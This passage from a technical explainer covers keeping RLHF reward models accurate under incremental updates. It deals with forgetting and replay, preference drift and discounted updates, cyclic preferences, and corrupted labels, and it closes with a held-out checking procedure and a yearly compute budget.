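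Averages can hide the damage, as in the third row, where the average margin between preferred and rejected responses roughly doubled while accuracy fell by 10 points. The gradients for the new objective were almost perpendicular to those for the old one, so a method that only removes directly opposing gradients would have removed little.

Nie and colleagues report what happens when a developer keeps the old data. Each row below shows a reward model for Meta's chat characters, trained on all comparisons up to the row's date in 2024. The columns show its accuracy on each batch of comparisons taken from existing conversations.

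| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Accuracy on the September batch never fell by more than a point. But each model did badly on batches it had not yet trained on, and when annotators chatted with the characters live, accuracy on future batches was only 50% to 55%. Training on new batches also did little to improve accuracy on old ones, so Nie and colleagues concluded that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. If so, later data will not replace what the model learned from a discarded batch.

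Evidence is mixed on how well online reinforcement learning protects policies from forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that it causes less forgetting than supervised training because it tends to find solutions close to the starting model in KL divergence. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that it causes catastrophic forgetting on a sequence of newer tasks that combine images and reasoning. Reward models learn from fixed labels, as in supervised training, so they probably lack this partial protection. The full-network test by Li and colleagues took all 20 of its parts from one set of prompts, so it provides little evidence about forgetting.

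The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes stored comparisons into each update. Replaying one old comparison for every new one doubles the training computation, but the computation per new comparison stays constant. *COPR* (2024) instead penalises changes to old behaviour by adding constraints that preserve old preferences while the policy learns new ones. A full refit on all the data avoids the problem but requires more computation. It also gave the best results in Wolf and colleagues' experiments.

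### Preferences that drift

Old comparisons can also become wrong. Suppose labellers preferred long answers to short ones 70% of the time in 9,000 comparisons, but only 30% of the time in the latest 1,000. A reward model refit on all 10,000 predicts 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. The prediction would fall to 50% only after another 8,000 comparisons at the new rate. A one-pass update has the same problem, because ℋ gives equal weight to old and new evidence.

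In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) explain that a model that weights all comparisons equally treats such a change as label noise. They instead multiply the loss for each comparison by γ raised to the power of the comparison's age, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.999 per comparison, the prediction in the example is 45% after the first 1,000 new comparisons and 32% after 3,000. They simulated drift by switching between reward models when labelling the data. Their version of DPO did much better than ordinary DPO when preferences changed and about as well when they did not. However, it trains on a stored dataset with a date for every comparison, so it doesn't reduce the computation needed for refitting.

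Lee and Oh (2026), in *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent*, build discounting into the one-pass update. Before processing a comparison, the learner ages the curvature matrix:

A = γℋ + (1 − γ)λI

It then takes the usual step with A in place of ℋ and stores A plus the curvature of the new comparison. The second term keeps the matrix from shrinking below λI in directions that no recent comparison has tested.

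For evenly matched comparisons with a single feature and z = 1, the ordinary ℋ reaches 2,500 after 10,000 comparisons and keeps growing. With γ = 0.999, ℋ levels off at about 250. Its steps therefore stay about ten times as large as the ordinary steps at 10,000 comparisons, so the estimate can follow a change.

The update takes O(d³) time and O(d²) memory, neither of which grows with t. Ageing changes the matrix in every direction, so the learner has to invert it from scratch instead of correcting the stored inverse. For a last layer with 4,096 features, the inversion still takes far less work than computing the features.

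Lee and Oh prove that the error in the estimate, measured in the local norm, is at most β plus a drift term. The drift term adds up past changes in the true weights and counts older changes less. Ville's inequality no longer applies to the discounted sum, so they bound the error separately at each time t, allowing a failure probability of 6δ/(π²t²). These probabilities add up to δ over all t.

They measure regret against the best action under the current preferences. If P is the total distance that the true weights move, the regret is of order

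√κ · d^(3/4) · P^(1/4) · T^(3/4)

up to logarithms. This matches the best guarantee for discounted refits. If the weights instead jump Γ times, the regret is of order κ^(1/3)·d^(2/3)·Γ^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The best discounted refit avoids the factor of κ^(1/3), but no efficient way of computing one of its steps is known.

The regret bounds are for bandits that observe successes, although the error bound also applies to feature differences. These regret bounds are too loose for a language model. With d = 4,096, P = 1 and a million rounds, the expression exceeds 16 million even without κ, but the learner can lose at most one success per round, or one million in total. The theory also assumes that preferences change independently of the noise in the feedback, which may be false if the model's own answers influence its users. In simulations with five features and 5,000 rounds, the discounted method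 had the lowest regret of the algorithms tested, both when the weights rotated gradually and after they suddenly reversed.

Choosing γ is difficult because the best value depends on P, which nobody knows in advance. With the numbers above, Lee and Oh's formula gives 1 − γ ≈ 0.000011, a memory of about 90,000 comparisons, or two months of votes at 1,500 a day. A much shorter memory would leave too few comparisons to estimate 4,096 weights, so the model cannot follow fast changes in all of them at once.

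Discounting also removes old comparisons that are still correct. Before using it, a developer should ask current labellers to rejudge a sample of old pairs. If they disagree with the old labels more often than with each other, preferences have drifted. Some drift comes from the developer's own decisions. Meta's team changed its annotation guidelines after one version of its model used too many emojis, but otherwise kept them as constant as possible. Nie and colleagues credit this consistency for the lack of conflict between batches.

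### Preferences that no reward can describe

Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the data contain only comparisons of A with B and B with C, the Bradley–Terry model fits them perfectly but predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, when the true figure is 30%. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives A, B and C equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair.

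When a reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, the reward it fits depends on which responses they compared. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that this remains true with unlimited data, whereas a model that directly predicts the winner of each pair avoids this if it can represent the preferences exactly. In online RLHF, the policy generates the responses people compare, so the best-fitting reward can change as the policy changes, even if people's preferences stay the same. A full refit does not fix this, because it fits the same kind of reward model.

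One sign of this failure is a direct pairwise model that is clearly more accurate than the reward model on the same data. Nie and colleagues trained both kinds, and the pairwise model was 1.5 to 2 points more accurate on pairs where three annotators agreed, so the Bradley–Terry assumption probably reduced their reward model's accuracy only slightly.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* uses a model that can represent cycles:

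P(a beats a′) = σ(φᵀΘφ′)

Here φ and φ′ are the features of the two responses, and Θ is a d × d matrix that changes sign when transposed. Swapping the responses therefore turns a probability of 70% into 30%. With two features, Θ has one unknown number. If A, B and C are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, setting that number to 0.98 reproduces the cycle.

The paper analyses two algorithms, and neither offers a way to update Θ with little computation. Greedy Sampling fits Θ by maximum likelihood in every round and then computes an equilibrium policy, one that no other policy beats once the penalty for departing from the starting model is included. Its regret grows only as (log T)², provided a separate exploration policy covers all feature directions. Explore-Then-Commit fits Θ only once, after an initial period of exploration. The paper describes its learner as "tractable (not necessarily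 efficient)".

A one-pass update is possible in principle, because φᵀΘφ′ is linear in Θ. But with 4,096 features, Θ has 8.4 million free entries, and their curvature matrix would need about 280 terabytes. A developer would first have to compress the features. Compressing them to 64, for example, would leave only 2,016 free entries and make the update easy. The developer would also need the features of both responses, and a stored z does not contain enough information to recover them.

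### Bad labels and new models

Suppose labellers prefer one style to another 70% of the time, but a bug in the labelling interface reverses 2,000 of their 10,000 labels. The reward model learns a preference of 62%. A developer who kept the data can drop the 2,000 labels, or flip them back, and refit. Otherwise, the developer can only dilute the error with new labels, and it would take 70,000 further correct labels to bring the estimate up to 69%.

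For a linear model with stored features, the developer doesn't even need to refit. To remove most of the bad comparisons' effect, the developer can subtract their curvature from ℋ and take one corrective step. This takes about as much computation as processing the comparisons the first time.

Changing to a new base model causes a bigger loss. The weights θ and the matrix ℋ have no meaning without the features they were built on, so a developer who discarded the old comparisons has to start again. The old reward model can label new pairs for its successor, but the successor inherits its mistakes. Collecting the Llama 2 comparisons again would take labellers about 35,000 hours for the reading alone, while storing them takes 6 GB.

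### A checking procedure

A developer who updates incrementally should set aside some comparisons from every round and never train on them, even in a full refit. Accuracy on each round's held-out comparisons shows whether the reward model is forgetting.

These held-out sets need better labels than the training data. Nie and colleagues compared existing reward models with newly trained ones on pairs from user traffic. When each pair had one randomly chosen label, the trained models that score each response separately reached 58.9% to 60.2% accuracy, compared with 59.0% before training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to about 71%, so evaluation with single labels missed nearly all the improvement. Training on single labels worked about as well as training on unanimous ones, so only the held-out pairs need the extra labels.

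A reward model is calibrated if responses with a predicted 80% chance of winning win about 80% of the time. Unanimous pairs are unsuitable for checking this because they exaggerate labellers' preferences. If 70% of labellers prefer a response, three who agree will choose it 93% of the time. The developer should instead use one random label per pair, include the pairs that divided the annotators, and take responses from the newest policy. With 200 pairs that have similar predictions, the standard error of the win rate is about 3 points. If responses with a predicted 80% chance win only 65% of the time, the policy is probably producing responses too different from the reward model's training data.

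An occasional full refit provides a reference for both checks, and the pattern of errors suggests the cause.

| Observation | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The refit is better on old rounds only | Forgetting | More replay |
| Current labellers reject old labels | Drift | Discounting |
| Rebuilding ℋ changes the uncertainties a lot | Changed features | Rebuild ℋ more often |
| A pairwise model beats even the refit | Bradley–Terry is wrong | Use a pairwise model |

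The developer in the earlier example trains an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 1,500 votes a day. Each month, the developer sets aside 600 comparisons and buys two more labels for each. From the second month, labellers also judge 200 old pairs again. The table gives one year's computation on an H100, at the speed assumed earlier.

| Step | Frequency | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Train on new comparisons | Every 100 votes | 29 |
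| Replay one old comparison per new one | Every 100 votes | 29 |
| Rebuild ℋ for the last layer from up to 100,000 comparisons | Monthly | 20 |
| Score all held-out comparisons | Monthly | 1 |
| Refit on all the data | After months 3, 6 and 12 | 51 |
| Total | | 130 |

Refitting after every 100 votes would take 80,000 GPU-hours. Refitting monthly without incremental updates would take 190, but the model would be up to a month out of date.

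After three months, there are 1,800 held-out pairs. If labellers agree on half of them and the two models disagree on a tenth of those, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 1 point. If the refit model is more than 2 points more accurate, that is a good reason to replace the incremental model.

The extra labels cost more than the computation. The schedule needs 16,600 of them in a year, or about 415 hours of reading. A developer with less money could buy the extra labels only for the newest round and a few of the oldest, where drift and forgetting are easiest to see.
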